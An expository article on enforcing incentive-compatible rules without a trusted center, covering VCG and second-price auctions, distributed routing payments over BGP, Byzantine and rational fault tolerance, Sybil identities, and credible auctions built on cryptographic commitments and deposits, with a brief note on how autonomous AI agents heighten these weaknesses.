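# Enforcing incentive-compatible rules among AI agents without a trusted central authority

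## What a mechanism needs from its center, and what is lost without one

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with writing rules for participants who have their own aims and hold information nobody else can check. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the participants' reports or actions into an outcome and payments. Auctions are the standard example; voting procedures and schemes for sharing network capacity are others. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes the field as "game theory run in reverse" because the designer picks the outcome first, then looks for a game whose self-interested players will produce it. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces this approach to papers by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1972 and 1973, which also introduced incentive compatibility. Rules are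 incentive-compatible when each participant does best by following them, given that the others do.

The theory normally assumes a center, a trusted party that collects the reports, carries messages, computes the outcome and enforces it. An auction house or a government department can fill that role. Software agents that trade across the Internet for owners who have never met often have no such party, and must then run the mechanism themselves. Dash, Jennings and Parkes (2003) pointed out in *Computational-Mechanism Design* that the agents that implement the rules also stand to gain from bending them.

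### An auction with an honest center

Suppose one item is up for auction, and Ann values it at 10, Ben at 7 and Cal at 4. Each value is known only to its bidder. The argument is the same whether the bidders are people or programs. In a second-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, Ann wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

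None of them can do better by lying. Ann's bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. If she bids 8, the price is still 7. If she bids 6, she loses an item worth 3 more to her than its price. Ben could win by bidding 11, but he would then pay 10 for something he values at 7. The same reasoning holds for any bids the rivals might make. Economists call such a mechanism strategyproof, meaning that honest reporting is best whatever the others do.

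Ex post Nash equilibrium is a weaker guarantee, under which nobody gains by deviating alone, even knowing the others' private information, provided the others follow the rules. Dash and colleagues give the example of an ordinary rising-price auction. Bidding up step by step until the price reaches one's value is best if the rivals do the same. But if a rival has resolved to bid up to a million dollars once the price reaches a particular number, a bidder may do better by jumping past that number. Bayesian equilibrium is weaker still, because a strategy, honest or otherwise, need only be best on average, given correct beliefs about how the others' values are distributed.

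The second-price auction is the simplest case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which picks the outcome of highest total value and charges each participant the loss it causes the others. Write $k^*$ for the chosen outcome, $v_j(k^*)$ for participant $j$'s reported value for it, and $V_{-i}$ for the highest total value the others could reach if $i$ were absent. Participant $i$ pays

$$p_i = V_{-i} - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(k^*).$$

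Without Ann, the item would go to Ben, who values it at 7. With Ann present, Ben and Cal get nothing, so she pays 7 − 0 = 7. The others get a total value of 10 with or without Ben, so he pays 10 − 10 = 0. Honesty is best because a participant's gain, its value minus its payment, equals the total value of the chosen outcome minus $V_{-i}$. Its report cannot change $V_{-i}$, and an honest report leads the center to choose the outcome with the largest total value.

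### The same three bids without one

That argument holds only while participant $i$ cannot influence $V_{-i}$, and the center's main purpose is to prevent that influence. Problems arise as soon as someone with a stake in the result takes over any of the center's tasks.

If the seller collects the reports in a sealed second-price auction, the seller can read the bids of 10, 7 and 4 and add a bid of 9 under an invented name. Ann, who bid 10, then pays 9 instead of 7, and she cannot tell an invented rival from a real one. Economists call a mechanism credible when its operator gains nothing from cheating in ways that no single participant could detect, so this auction is not credible. Dash and colleagues thought that this kind of distrust had helped keep Internet auctions rare.

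Relaying messages is just as open to manipulation. If Ben's bid reaches the seller only through Ann's computer, Ann deletes it and pays 4. If Ann's bid goes through Ben's computer, Ben deletes her bid of 10, wins, and also pays 4. Ben's deletion does more harm because the item goes to someone who values it at 7 instead of someone who values it at 10.

Now suppose that the bidders compute the result themselves, and that Ann's share of the work is to find the best outcome for the others without her. The right answer is to give the item to Ben. Ann can lower her payment to 4 by reporting that she found nothing better than giving it to Cal, or to 0 by reporting that she found nothing at all. Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, show that in any VCG mechanism that participants compute together, each of them prefers to obstruct the search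 for $V_{-i}$. The lie is easy to spot when there is only one item. But when there are many items and bids on combinations, finding the best allocation is a hard computation, and it can be hard to tell whether a participant hid a better allocation or failed to find one.

Dropping $V_{-i}$ from the formula would remove the temptation. Each participant would then receive the others' total value, and Parkes and Shneidman prove that participants would compute faithfully under such payments. However, with the bids above, Ann would pay nothing and Ben and Cal would receive 10 each, so someone would have to provide 20 to give Ann an item she values at 10. A system with no center usually has no one to provide that money.

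Even a correct result needs someone to enforce it. Ann can take the item without paying the 7 she owes. The seller, having learned that Ann would go to 10, can refuse to sell at 7 and ask for 9. Bidders who expect this have reason to hide their values from the start, and then the price is no longer based on honest bids. Parkes and Shneidman distribute the computing but leave enforcement with a center, to which every participant has a direct, trusted channel. They aim for a "faithful implementation", a distributed mechanism in which participants choose to report, forward messages and compute as specified. Their solution concept is ex post Nash equilibrium, because one participant's correct work is of little use if the others send nonsense.

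### From mechanisms to protocols

Monderer and Tennenholtz (1999) pointed out in *Distributed Games* that the economic literature tacitly assumes every agent has its own line to the center. On most real networks, some agents relay other agents' messages. Encryption alone does not make relaying safe, because a relaying agent can destroy a message it cannot read.

Their remedy needs two routes from each bidder to the center with no relaying agent in common. The bidder writes its value as a string of bits, say 110, and draws a random string of the same length, say 011. It then forms a third string with a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree, here 101. It sends the random string by one route and the third string by the other. The center compares them by the same rule and recovers 110. An agent on either route sees only random bits. If it alters them, it replaces the rival's bid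 with an unpredictable one. If it destroys them, the center notices that a string is missing and cancels the sale, so no one gets anything.

This works when all values are equally likely. Otherwise a bidder may gain by scrambling a rival's bid, even without knowing what the result will be. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, a rival has a high value with probability ¾ and a low value with probability ¼, and one bit encodes which. A relaying bidder who replaces that bit with a coin flip cuts the chance of facing a high bid from ¾ to ½. Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore use two bits. Three of the four possible strings stand for "high" and one for "low", and a bidder with a high value picks one of the three at random. A scrambled message then decodes as "high" with probability ¾, the same as an unscrambled one, so scrambling gains nothing. They prove that, on any network with two such routes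 for every bidder, a protocol of this kind can reproduce whatever a standard mechanism achieves. For ring networks, they give a variant that also withstands groups who deviate together, if the original mechanism did.

Monderer and Tennenholtz still have to assume that the center obeys its own protocol. Their deterrent is also weak when the relaying bidder expects to gain little from the auction. Cal, who will probably lose anyway, gives up almost nothing by wrecking the sale, and the proof requires only that he not profit from doing so.

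### Selfish participants and broken ones

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may deviate from its instructions in any way, whether through malice, a bug or a crash. A rational participant deviates only when it gains by doing so. Classic Byzantine-tolerant protocols keep a group of computers in agreement as long as the faulty ones stay below some limit, often a third. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) explains that such a limit doesn't help against self-interest, because where every participant may gain by deviating, every participant may deviate.

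*BAR Primer*, by Clement, Li and colleagues, analyzes a well-known protocol by Dolev and Strong in which a leader broadcasts a value and the other computers sign it and pass it on, so that all non-faulty computers settle on the same value. Sending messages uses bandwidth. In a group of ten computers, of which up to two may be faulty, each computer should forward a non-faulty leader's value to eight others. But a computer can forward it to only two, because other computers will send it to the rest. The result is the same and the computer uses less bandwidth, so following the protocol is not an equilibrium. If all the non-faulty computers cut back this way, agreement can fail. Suppose the leader sends the value to three computers, two of them faulty and silent, and the third forwards it only to those same two. The leader and the third computer then adopt the value, while the other six non-faulty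 computers conclude that the leader was faulty.

A design that accounts only for selfishness may collapse when a single participant breaks down and acts against its own interest. Aiyer and colleagues built a shared backup service that tolerates any number of selfish users, as long as fewer than a third of users are Byzantine. But a trusted authority decided who could join, and users who colluded counted as Byzantine.

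### Blockchains, smart contracts and Sybil identities

A blockchain is a digital ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a report for NIST, the US standards agency, describe such ledgers as tamper-evident and tamper-resistant, and usually without a central authority. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, the computers that approve new entries, called validators, each post a deposit, or stake, which they can lose for provable misconduct, a penalty called slashing. Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo (2026), in *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*, note that the usual security proofs assume fewer than a third of validators are Byzantine and the rest are honest, whereas real validators take part for profit and may accept bribes. The proofs guarantee nothing if that assumption fails. Their own design does not need honest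 validators, but users must pass on the approvals they receive and wait before relying on them. It also needs at least one honest record-keeping computer that has been online from the start, although nobody has to know which one it is.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and moves them automatically under fixed conditions. Ann, Ben and Cal could each lock money in a contract that compares their bids, transfers the item to Ann and sends 7 to the seller. This handles computing and enforcing for assets recorded on the same blockchain, but does less for the other tasks. Bids on a public ledger are visible unless the bidders seal them cryptographically, and validators decide which messages to include. Avarikioti and colleagues use the fees transactions carry to calculate the cost of bribing validators to leave them out. Removing Ben's bid would save Ann 3, however small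 its fee. A contract also cannot observe whether the seller has shipped a parcel, so it depends on an oracle, a procedure that supplies a smart contract with facts from outside its blockchain.

Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party controls and presents as separate participants. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, argues that they are always possible in practice without a central authority to vouch for identities. A system can require each identity to solve a puzzle, but a party with ten times the minimum computing power can then pass as ten identities, or as any number if the tests do not all take place at once. Proof-of-stake blockchains avoid the problem by counting coins instead of identities. Mechanisms that count identities remain vulnerable, and one property they lose is strategyproofness. Yokoo (2010), in *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms*, gives an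 example in which one bidder values two goods at 6 and 5, and a rival would pay 8 for the pair but nothing for either alone. Under VCG, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 8. If the same bidder uses two identities, one bidding 6 for the first good and the other 5 for the second, the bidder pays 8 − 5 = 3 for the first and 8 − 6 = 2 for the second, for a total of 5. Yokoo also reports that no auction for combinations of goods can both rule out such gains and always reach an efficient allocation.

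AI agents, programs that act for an owner with little supervision, make each of these weaknesses easier to exploit. Agents can hold funds, and some already pay for services on their own, so an agent can default on a debt without any person taking part. Copying an agent costs almost nothing, so a bidder can create many false bidders at little expense. Agents also act faster than courts. Dash and colleagues observed that commitment in ordinary commerce rests on procedures and laws that are much less settled online, and a judgment months after a trade is of little use if the agent's account is empty and nobody can find its owner. Where courts are out of reach, a penalty has to come from money the agent put up before the trade or business it stands to lose afterwards.

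## Internet routing priced by the networks themselves

The Internet consists of thousands of networks with separate owners, including universities, companies and service providers. Data travels in packets, which often cross several other networks between the sender's and the receiver's. Carrying a packet costs each of these networks something, and only its owner knows how much. No one is an obvious choice for a central authority, since some of the owners compete with one another and no outsider has the power to tell them all which routes to use. *Distributed algorithmic mechanism design*, a textbook chapter named after the study of mechanisms with no trusted center, treats routing between networks as the archetypal example.

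### Prices worked out by the networks that owe them

In 2002, Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues, in *A BGP-based Mechanism for Lowest-Cost Routing*, proposed paying networks for the traffic they carry. Each network declares a cost per packet, packets take the route with the lowest total cost, and the sending network pays every network along the way. Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that only one pricing rule makes honest declarations best while paying nothing to networks that carry no traffic. It is a form of VCG. For a packet from $i$ to $j$, a network $k$ on the cheapest route receives

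$$p^k_{ij} = c_k + (\text{cost of the cheapest route avoiding } k) - (\text{cost of the cheapest route}),$$

where $c_k$ is the cost that $k$ declared. The rule requires that the remaining networks can still reach one another when any single network drops out. Otherwise there may be no route avoiding $k$, and the price is undefined.

Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, give a small example. A packet from network X to network Z can go through D and C, at a cost of 1 each, or through A, at a cost of 5. C receives its own cost plus the amount saved by avoiding A, which is 1 + (5 − 2) = 4 per packet.

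If senders paid each network its declared cost, C would have reason to exaggerate. By declaring 3, it would keep the traffic and earn 3 per packet instead of 1. It might also declare 5. X's packets would then switch to A's route, raising the true cost of carrying them from 2 to 5, but C could make up the lost income on packets from D to Z, for which it would now collect 5.

Under the VCG price, C gains nothing by exaggerating its cost. If C declares 3, the route through C appears to cost 4, and C receives 3 + (5 − 4) = 4 as before. If C declares 5, it loses X's traffic and a profit of 3 on each packet. Its fee for D's packets does not rise, because that fee also depends only on what the other networks declare. Understating its cost doesn't raise C's fee either, and can only win it traffic for which the fee is less than the cost of carrying it.

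This honesty can be expensive for the sender. D also receives 4, so X pays 8 for a route that costs 2. Feigenbaum and colleagues give an example in which a network with a cost of 1 receives 9, and they note that the excess has no upper limit in theory. To estimate the excess in practice, they took a map of 9,107 networks, selected 5,773 that met the condition on alternative routes, and set every network's cost to 1. The average price was 1.44 and the highest was 9. They expected similar results with unequal costs, but did not test this. When all costs are equal, a detour costs more only if it crosses more networks, so the test probably understates how much senders would overpay.

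The networks compute the prices themselves by extending the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which they already use to tell their neighbors which destinations they can reach and by what route. Each network keeps a table of the price it owes each carrier on its routes, with every entry starting at infinity. Each message from a neighbor implies an upper limit on some price, and the network keeps the lowest limit it has found. For example, when X learns that A has a direct link to Z, it can work out that avoiding C costs at most 5, so it lowers C's price to 1 + 5 − 2 = 4. On the map of 5,773 networks, the routes would take up to 8 rounds of messages to settle, and the prices would settle at most 11 rounds later.

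The weakness is that X calculates its own bill. Feigenbaum and colleagues ask "what is to stop them from running a different algorithm", and leave the question open. X could enter a price of 1 for C instead of 4. C could likewise understate the prices it owes for packets it sends. And if X's payment record passes through C on its way to whoever collects the money, C could raise the amount. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that networks could detect cheating if they signed every message and verified their neighbors' signatures, but they wanted a solution that did not need a new system for managing cryptographic keys.

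### Reporting, forwarding and computing

Shneidman and Parkes took up that open question. They divide a participant's work into reporting its private information, passing on other participants' messages, and computing. A distributed mechanism is incentive-compatible if nobody gains by deviating from the rules for reporting, communication-compatible if the same is true for passing on messages, and algorithm-compatible if it is true for computing. Each definition assumes that the other participants follow the rules. If all three properties hold in the same ex post Nash equilibrium, the mechanism is a faithful implementation. The 2002 pricing scheme achieved only incentive compatibility. C had no reason to lie about its cost, but it could still alter X's payment record in transit or miscalculate its own bill.

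A participant can combine the three kinds of deviation, so checking each one separately isn't enough. A false cost that loses money by itself might make money when combined with a corrupted table. Shneidman and Parkes therefore require that passing on messages correctly be best for a participant whatever it reports and computes, and that computing correctly be best whatever it reports and passes on. Once both conditions hold, the only deviation left is a false report, which gains nothing if the centralized version of the mechanism is strategyproof.

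Computing is the hardest part to secure, because a false calculation can lead to outcomes that no false report could produce. C's fee depends on the cost of the cheapest route without C, so if C had to help find that route, it would gain if the search missed it. If C hid A's route and the next alternative cost 20, C's fee would rise from 4 to 1 + (20 − 2) = 19. Ann had the same incentive in the auction. In their companion paper on VCG mechanisms, Parkes and Shneidman offer three design principles for addressing this problem, but all three still rely on a center for reports and enforcement.

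Under the partition principle, the designer divides the work so that the center learns the correct $V_{-i}$, the highest total value the others could reach without participant $i$, whatever $i$ does. The simplest way is to solve the problem once with everyone and then once more for each participant, with that participant excluded. By the usual VCG argument, a participant that cannot change $V_{-i}$ can then gain only by maximizing the total value, which the honest calculation already does. The reports must still reach the center unaltered, because VCG credits each participant with the value that the others report for the outcome, and a participant that could alter those reports would inflate them.

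The information-revelation principle covers mechanisms in which participants only answer questions about their own preferences, such as whether they would buy at a given price. The center checks that each participant's answers are consistent, so that a single set of preferences could have produced them all. In a rising-price auction, for example, nobody may withdraw a bid or jump ahead of the current price. Any deviation then has the same effect as following the rules with different preferences, so it achieves no more than a false report to an honest center would. In a strategyproof mechanism, a participant gains nothing from such a report.

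Under the redundancy principle, the center divides the calculation into pieces and gives each piece to at least two participants. If their answers differ, the center repeats the calculation and punishes whoever got it wrong. As long as the other participant computes honestly, the center always detects a false answer, and the penalty is larger than anything a participant could gain by lying. The center can then safely let a participant help compute even the outcome that would occur if that participant were absent. Two participants who give the same wrong answer would escape punishment unless the center also checks some of the matching answers. Parkes and Shneidman suggest occasional checks, which require a center that can do the calculation itself.

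### Neighbors as checkers

The faithful version of the routing scheme relies mainly on redundancy. Every network's neighbors act as its checkers and repeat its calculations. A trusted bank compares the results, collects the payments and decides when each phase may end:

1. Every network declares its cost, and the networks pass these declarations on until all of them hold the same list. The bank then opens the next phase.
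2. The networks compute their routes and prices. Each network forwards every update it receives to all its neighbors, and they redo its calculations. When the messages stop, the bank asks each network and its checkers for a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the network's routing table. If the fingerprints differ, everyone repeats the phase. If they match, the bank compares the price tables in the same way.
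3. Traffic starts to flow, and the networks report what they owe. The bank collects the money and fines any network it catches cheating slightly more than the cheating would have earned.

Because the bank certifies each phase before the next one starts, Shneidman and Parkes can prove each phase safe on its own, without considering every combination of lies across phases.

Suppose X enters a price of 1 for C instead of 4. X's neighbors A and D have redone the calculation and got 4, so the fingerprints differ and the phase starts again. X might instead try to mislead its checkers by interfering with the messages they rely on. If A sends X a price update and X doesn't forward it to D, A and D will end up with different versions of X's table. Each price also carries a tag that names the neighbor whose message last changed it, so if X invents an update, its tags will not match the checkers' records.

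False routes are easier to catch. For any destination, at least one of X's neighbors lies on X's cheapest route, as D does on the route to Z. That neighbor already knows the correct cost, because the first phase gave everyone the same list. X also cannot submit a correct table and then follow a different one, because its neighbors keep checking it once traffic flows.

The checkers have no reason to cover for X, since a mismatch would only hold up the system. The penalty in the second phase is the delay, and the proof assumes that every network strongly dislikes delay. A company willing to take a loss to hurt a competitor might not mind it. Shneidman and Parkes acknowledge that such companies exist and that their model leaves them out. They also warn that a lost message or a crash can look like manipulation, so the system may punish a network that merely broke down.

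The bank does less than a full center would, because it compares calculations without performing them. But every network has to trust it to handle payments and penalties. Messages to and from the bank also need signatures, since otherwise C could alter X's payment record on the way. Shneidman and Parkes describe it as an open problem to have the self-interested networks operate the bank themselves.

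The scheme also does not protect against collusion. If a network and all its checkers agreed on the same false table, the fingerprints would match and the bank would detect nothing wrong. *Rationally Motivated Failure in Distributed Systems* (Shneidman, 2008), a doctoral thesis that extends the routing work, states that the protocol cannot prevent failures caused by collusion.

Another difficulty is that checking uses computing resources, and a checker earns nothing from it. The proofs assume that participants follow the rules whenever no deviation makes them strictly better off, but a participant that must use its own computing time is better off skipping the work if it can get away with it. Yet if computing used no resources, there would be little reason to distribute it. Parkes and Shneidman call this "a tricky place to be". The checking also adds message traffic. In Shneidman's simulations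 on real maps of the Internet, the faithful version multiplied a network's traffic by between 2 and 100, depending on how many neighbors it had. When the best-connected networks limited their number of neighbors, the multiple fell to between 2 and 10.

### Group decisions with only a bank

*M-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, 2008) applies the partition principle to a much wider class of problems. The agents must agree on a set of decisions, such as the times of many overlapping meetings, and each agent privately knows how much it values each option. A trusted bank is the only central authority.

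The agents first arrange the decisions in a tree. Starting from the bottom, each agent calculates its branch's best result for every choice that agents higher up might make, and sends these figures to the agent above. The agent at the top picks the choice with the highest total, and the decisions are passed back down. The agents then solve the problem again without each agent in turn. The others send the excluded agent no messages and ignore any it sends, so it cannot interfere. Each of the others then tells the bank how much better or worse off it would have been without that agent.

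In one of the paper's examples, the best joint decision is worth 6, 6 and 3 to agents 1, 2 and 3. Without agent 1, the decision would be worth 5 to agent 2 and 6 to agent 3. Agent 2 therefore reports that it gained 1 from agent 1's presence, agent 3 reports that it lost 3, and the bank charges agent 1 the difference of 2. Each report depends only on the reporting agent's own values, so agent 1 cannot influence the reports once the decisions with and without it are settled. An agent can still change its bill by misstating its values to change the joint decision, but it gains nothing by doing so. For example, agent 3, which pays nothing, could get its favorite option by exaggerating, but it would then pay 4 for an improvement worth 3.

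Solving the whole problem again with each agent excluded in turn would be slow in a large system. M-DPOP therefore reuses messages from the original calculation that the excluded agent could not have affected. In the meeting-scheduling experiments, this saved up to 87% of the additional computation. The saving fell to around 20% in problems where almost every decision affects every other.

The agents must rely on more than the bank. Petcu and colleagues also assume that some outside technique stops an agent from posing as several, since VCG is vulnerable to such Sybil identities. They further assume that agents are "rational but helpful", meaning that they do not harm others for no gain, which seems a lot to ask of competitors. The proof needs this assumption because agent 3 could otherwise claim to have lost 10 instead of 3, which would raise agent 1's bill without costing agent 3 anything.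 Nothing forces the agents to carry out the decision, so Petcu and colleagues assume that everyone suffers badly if the agents do not all adopt the same one, as when people turn up for a meeting at different times. Where that is not true, they suggest that a trusted party enforce the result.

The payments are also a loss to the group. In the three-agent example, the bank collects 4 out of a total value of 15, and in some experiments it took as much as 35%. The bank can't simply hand the money back, because agents who expected a refund might change their behavior to increase it.

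In *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025), the agents compute the outcome together because they are unwilling to reveal their full cost functions, but a central authority still charges them. Agents may decline to take part, but if they all decline, the authority imposes a large charge on everyone.

### Incentives in the protocol that networks use

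Shneidman tested both versions of the routing scheme in a simulator and wrote in 2008 that neither could run in a live system, partly because both assume that costs and routes never change. The closest to a practical trial that the thesis reports is work by Garg and Grosu, who built faithful protocols for a different mechanism and ran them on PlanetLab, a network of computers for research. On the real Internet, operators instead pay one another under contracts between neighboring networks. Typically a customer pays its provider for connectivity, and networks of similar standing may carry each other's traffic for free. BGP also lets each network choose routes by whatever policy it likes, and many do not look for the cheapest.

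In *Interdomain Routing and Games*, Levin, Schapira and Zohar (2008) examine whether networks have reason to follow BGP as it is, without payments or a bank. They model each network as having its own ranking of routes. Under BGP, a network picks the best route its neighbors offer and announces that choice to its neighbors. This process does not always settle. Suppose three networks can each reach a destination directly, but each prefers to go through the next one around a ring, provided the next one goes direct. At least one will always want to switch. Levin and colleagues assume that the networks' preferences contain no circular conflict of this kind, a condition that holds in a standard model of the Internet's commercial relationships.

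Even then, a network can gain by announcing a route it doesn't have. Levin and colleagues show that route verification fixes this by letting a network check that a route its neighbor announces is really available to that neighbor. Secure BGP, a proposed extension in which networks sign their announcements, would provide this check. A network could still misrepresent its preferences or hide routes from its neighbors, but they prove that no such manipulation gets it a better route if the others follow the protocol. Likewise, no group of any size can improve one member's route without making another member's worse.

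In this setting, signatures can replace the bank, and the result holds even under the collusion that defeats the checkers. However, the routes BGP selects may have a far lower total value than those VCG would select. The result also assumes that networks care only about the routes their own traffic takes.

In *Rationality and Traffic Attraction*, Goldberg, Halevi and colleagues (2008) drop that assumption. A commercial provider earns more when it carries more of its customers' traffic, so it also cares about incoming traffic. In their example, network b can reach a destination by route Q, which is worth 10 points to it, or by route R, which is worth 1. It earns another 100 points if network a sends its traffic through b, but a prefers its own direct link unless b uses R. If b announces its route truthfully, it gets 10 points for using Q or 101 for using R. If it announces R but sends the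 traffic over Q, it gets 110.

Secure BGP does not prevent this lie, because its signatures prove that a neighbor offered route R to b, but not that b uses it. Network a would also have trouble detecting the lie, because tracing which networks a packet has crossed is prone to error even when nobody is trying to deceive.

Goldberg and colleagues looked for extra conditions that would make honest announcements best again. If networks care only about whose traffic they attract, and not about the path it takes to reach them, Secure BGP combined with two restrictions is enough. Neighbors must always agree on which of two routes is better, and a network that announces a route to a neighbor must also announce to that neighbor every route it ranks at least as high. The example violates the first restriction, because b prefers Q and a prefers R. If networks also care about the path, the conditions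 are even stricter and may require a network to judge routes only by the neighbor that offers them. Goldberg and colleagues call such restrictions unrealistic.

The payments that Feigenbaum and colleagues proposed would give networks the same motive to attract traffic, since a network profits whenever its fee exceeds its cost. In Shneidman's extended version, neighbors also check that packets follow the agreed routes. On the real Internet, this monitoring takes substantial resources. Goldberg and colleagues explain that test packets must be indistinguishable from ordinary ones, because a network could otherwise send the tests along the announced route and everything else along another. The overhead usually grows with the amount of traffic, and every network on the route has to take part.

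## Sealed-bid auctions run by an auctioneer nobody trusts

The routing schemes guard against cheating by participants but rely on a trusted bank to handle the money. In an auction, the center often has the most to gain from cheating, because the seller or a hired auctioneer reads the bids, announces the price and collects the money. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, asked which auctions a self-interested auctioneer would run honestly.

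In Akbarpour and Li's model, the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately, as if by telephone, and wants as much revenue as possible. Each bidder observes only what the auctioneer tells them, whether they won, and what they paid. They call a deviation from the rules safe if what each bidder observes could also have happened in an honest auction against some set of rivals. An auction is credible if no safe deviation earns the auctioneer more, on average, than following the rules.

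### The auction trilemma

An auction is static if each bidder acts only once, knowing nothing about the others' bids. It is optimal if it earns the seller the highest expected revenue possible when bidders act in their own interest. Akbarpour and Li prove that no optimal auction is static, strategyproof and credible at once. They also prove that three familiar formats have two of these properties each when run with a reserve price, below which the seller will not sell. They assume that the bidders' values are independent draws from one known distribution and that only the winner pays.

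The second-price auction is static and strategyproof, but it is not credible. If Ann, Ben and Cal bid 10, 7 and 4, the auctioneer can invent a bid of 9.99 and charge Ann 9.99 instead of 7. Any static auction has this weakness if the winner's price depends on the other bids, because the auctioneer sees every bid before naming a price and will name the highest price the winner could believe.

The first-price auction is static and credible. The winner pays their own bid, so the auctioneer cannot charge Ann more than she offered, and selling to anyone else brings in less. The auction is not strategyproof, because Ann gains nothing by bidding her full value of 10. To profit, she has to bid less, by an amount that depends on what she guesses Ben will bid.

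The ascending auction is strategyproof and credible, but not static, because the auctioneer keeps asking bidders to go one step higher until only one is left. Each bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches their value. The auctioneer can invent a rival to push the price up, but the last real bidder may then quit. Suppose Ann's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, which makes 5 the best reserve price. She has accepted 5 and everyone else has quit. The auctioneer can sell at 5, or invent a rival and ask for 6. Ann accepts 6 with probability 4/5, so the lie brings in 4.8 on average, less than selling at 5.

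If the reserve had been 2, asking Ann for 3 would have brought in 2.63 on average, and the auctioneer would have earned more by lying. The ascending auction is therefore credible only if the reserve price is already the best one for the seller.

The rule that a bidder who quits cannot win also matters. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg, 2022) describes a variant in which the auctioneer raises the price for everyone at once and, if all the remaining bidders quit together, one of them wins at the previous price. The auctioneer can then keep raising the price until Ann quits, claim that an invented rival quit at the same moment, and charge her almost her full value.

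The drawback of the ascending auction is the number of rounds, which grows as the price steps get smaller. An auction for advertising space on a web page has to finish in milliseconds.

### Evidence of rigging

The evidence that sellers rig second-price auctions is anecdotal. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower. They also cite a 2017 report in Digiday, an advertising newsletter, that some online auctioneers raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. This has the same effect as inventing a second-highest bid. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out invented "chandelier" bids to give the impression of higher demand.

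*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) cites the US Justice Department's 2023 antitrust suit against Google. The suit alleged that Google had the power to manipulate its advertising auctions and charge advertisers more than it could in a competitive market.

None of this shows how common the practice is. A single bidder cannot detect a safe deviation, so cheating comes to light mainly when someone confesses or when buyers and sellers compare records. Distrust has still had consequences. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) reports that major advertising exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions because of a desire for transparency.

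### Sealed bids and deposits

Ferreira and Weinberg get around the trilemma with cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a digital message that hides its content until it is opened and cannot be changed once sent. In the first round of their auction, each bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment to a bid, and the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to everyone. In the second round, the bidders open their commitments and the auctioneer forwards the bids. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The auctioneer can't invent a bid of 9.99 after seeing Ann's 10, because all bids were committed in the first round.

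Fake bids would do no harm if the auctioneer had to open them all. A fake bid of 8, chosen without knowing the real bids, works like a reserve price of 8, and an auctioneer who has already set the best reserve price gains nothing from adding another. But the auction also needs a rule for bids that nobody opens. If it waited for them, a lost connection or a saboteur could stall it forever, and if it started again, the auctioneer would already know some of the real bids. The simple version of the auction therefore counts an unopened bid as zero.

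That rule lets the auctioneer choose which fake bids to open after seeing the real ones. Suppose only Ann and Cal take part, bidding 10 and 4, and the auctioneer has also committed to fake bids of 6, 8, 12 and 14. Once Ann and Cal have opened their bids, the auctioneer opens 6 and 8 and hides 12 and 14. Ann wins and pays 8 instead of 4. If she had bid 13, the auctioneer would also have opened the 12 and charged her 12.

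Ferreira and Weinberg's remedy is to require a deposit with every commitment. Anyone who fails to open a bid forfeits its deposit to the winner. The auctioneer made 4 by cheating Ann but would have lost the deposits on the two bids it hid, so a deposit of at least 2 per bid removes the gain.

A deposit of 2 would not be enough in every case. If the auctioneer had committed only to 8 and 12, hiding the 12 would have cost one deposit and left a profit of 2. But the auctioneer has to choose the fakes before seeing any bids, so the deposit should be judged by the auctioneer's average profit over all the bids that might arrive. One of Ferreira and Weinberg's examples has a single bidder whose value is equally likely to be 1 or 2. An honest auctioneer earns 1. Without deposits, a dishonest one commits to a fake bid of 2, opens it if the bidder has bid 2, and hides it otherwise. This earns 2 half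 the time and 1 half the time, or 1.5 on average. With a deposit of 1, hiding the fake leaves the auctioneer with nothing, so the average falls back to 1.

### How large the deposit must be

Whether any deposit is large enough depends on how often very high values occur. The calculation uses what economists call the virtual value of a bidder with value $v$,

$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)},$$

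where $F(v)$ is the probability that a value is at most $v$, and $f$ is the corresponding density. The economist Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that the expected revenue of a strategyproof auction equals the expected virtual value of the winner. In the simplest cases, the best reserve price $r$ is the point at which $\varphi$ reaches zero.

Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a deposit of $r$ is enough for distributions in which $\varphi$ rises at least as fast as $v$. The tails of these distributions are no heavier than those of the exponential distribution. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) gives a short version of the argument. If a fake bid is higher than the best real bid $v$, the auctioneer can sell only by hiding the fake and forfeiting a deposit of $r$. The sale brings in at most $v$, which leaves at most $v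 - r$. Since $\varphi$ is zero at $r$ and rises at least as fast as $v$, this is no more than $\varphi(v)$. Cheating therefore earns no more on average than the winner's virtual value, which the honest auction already maximizes.

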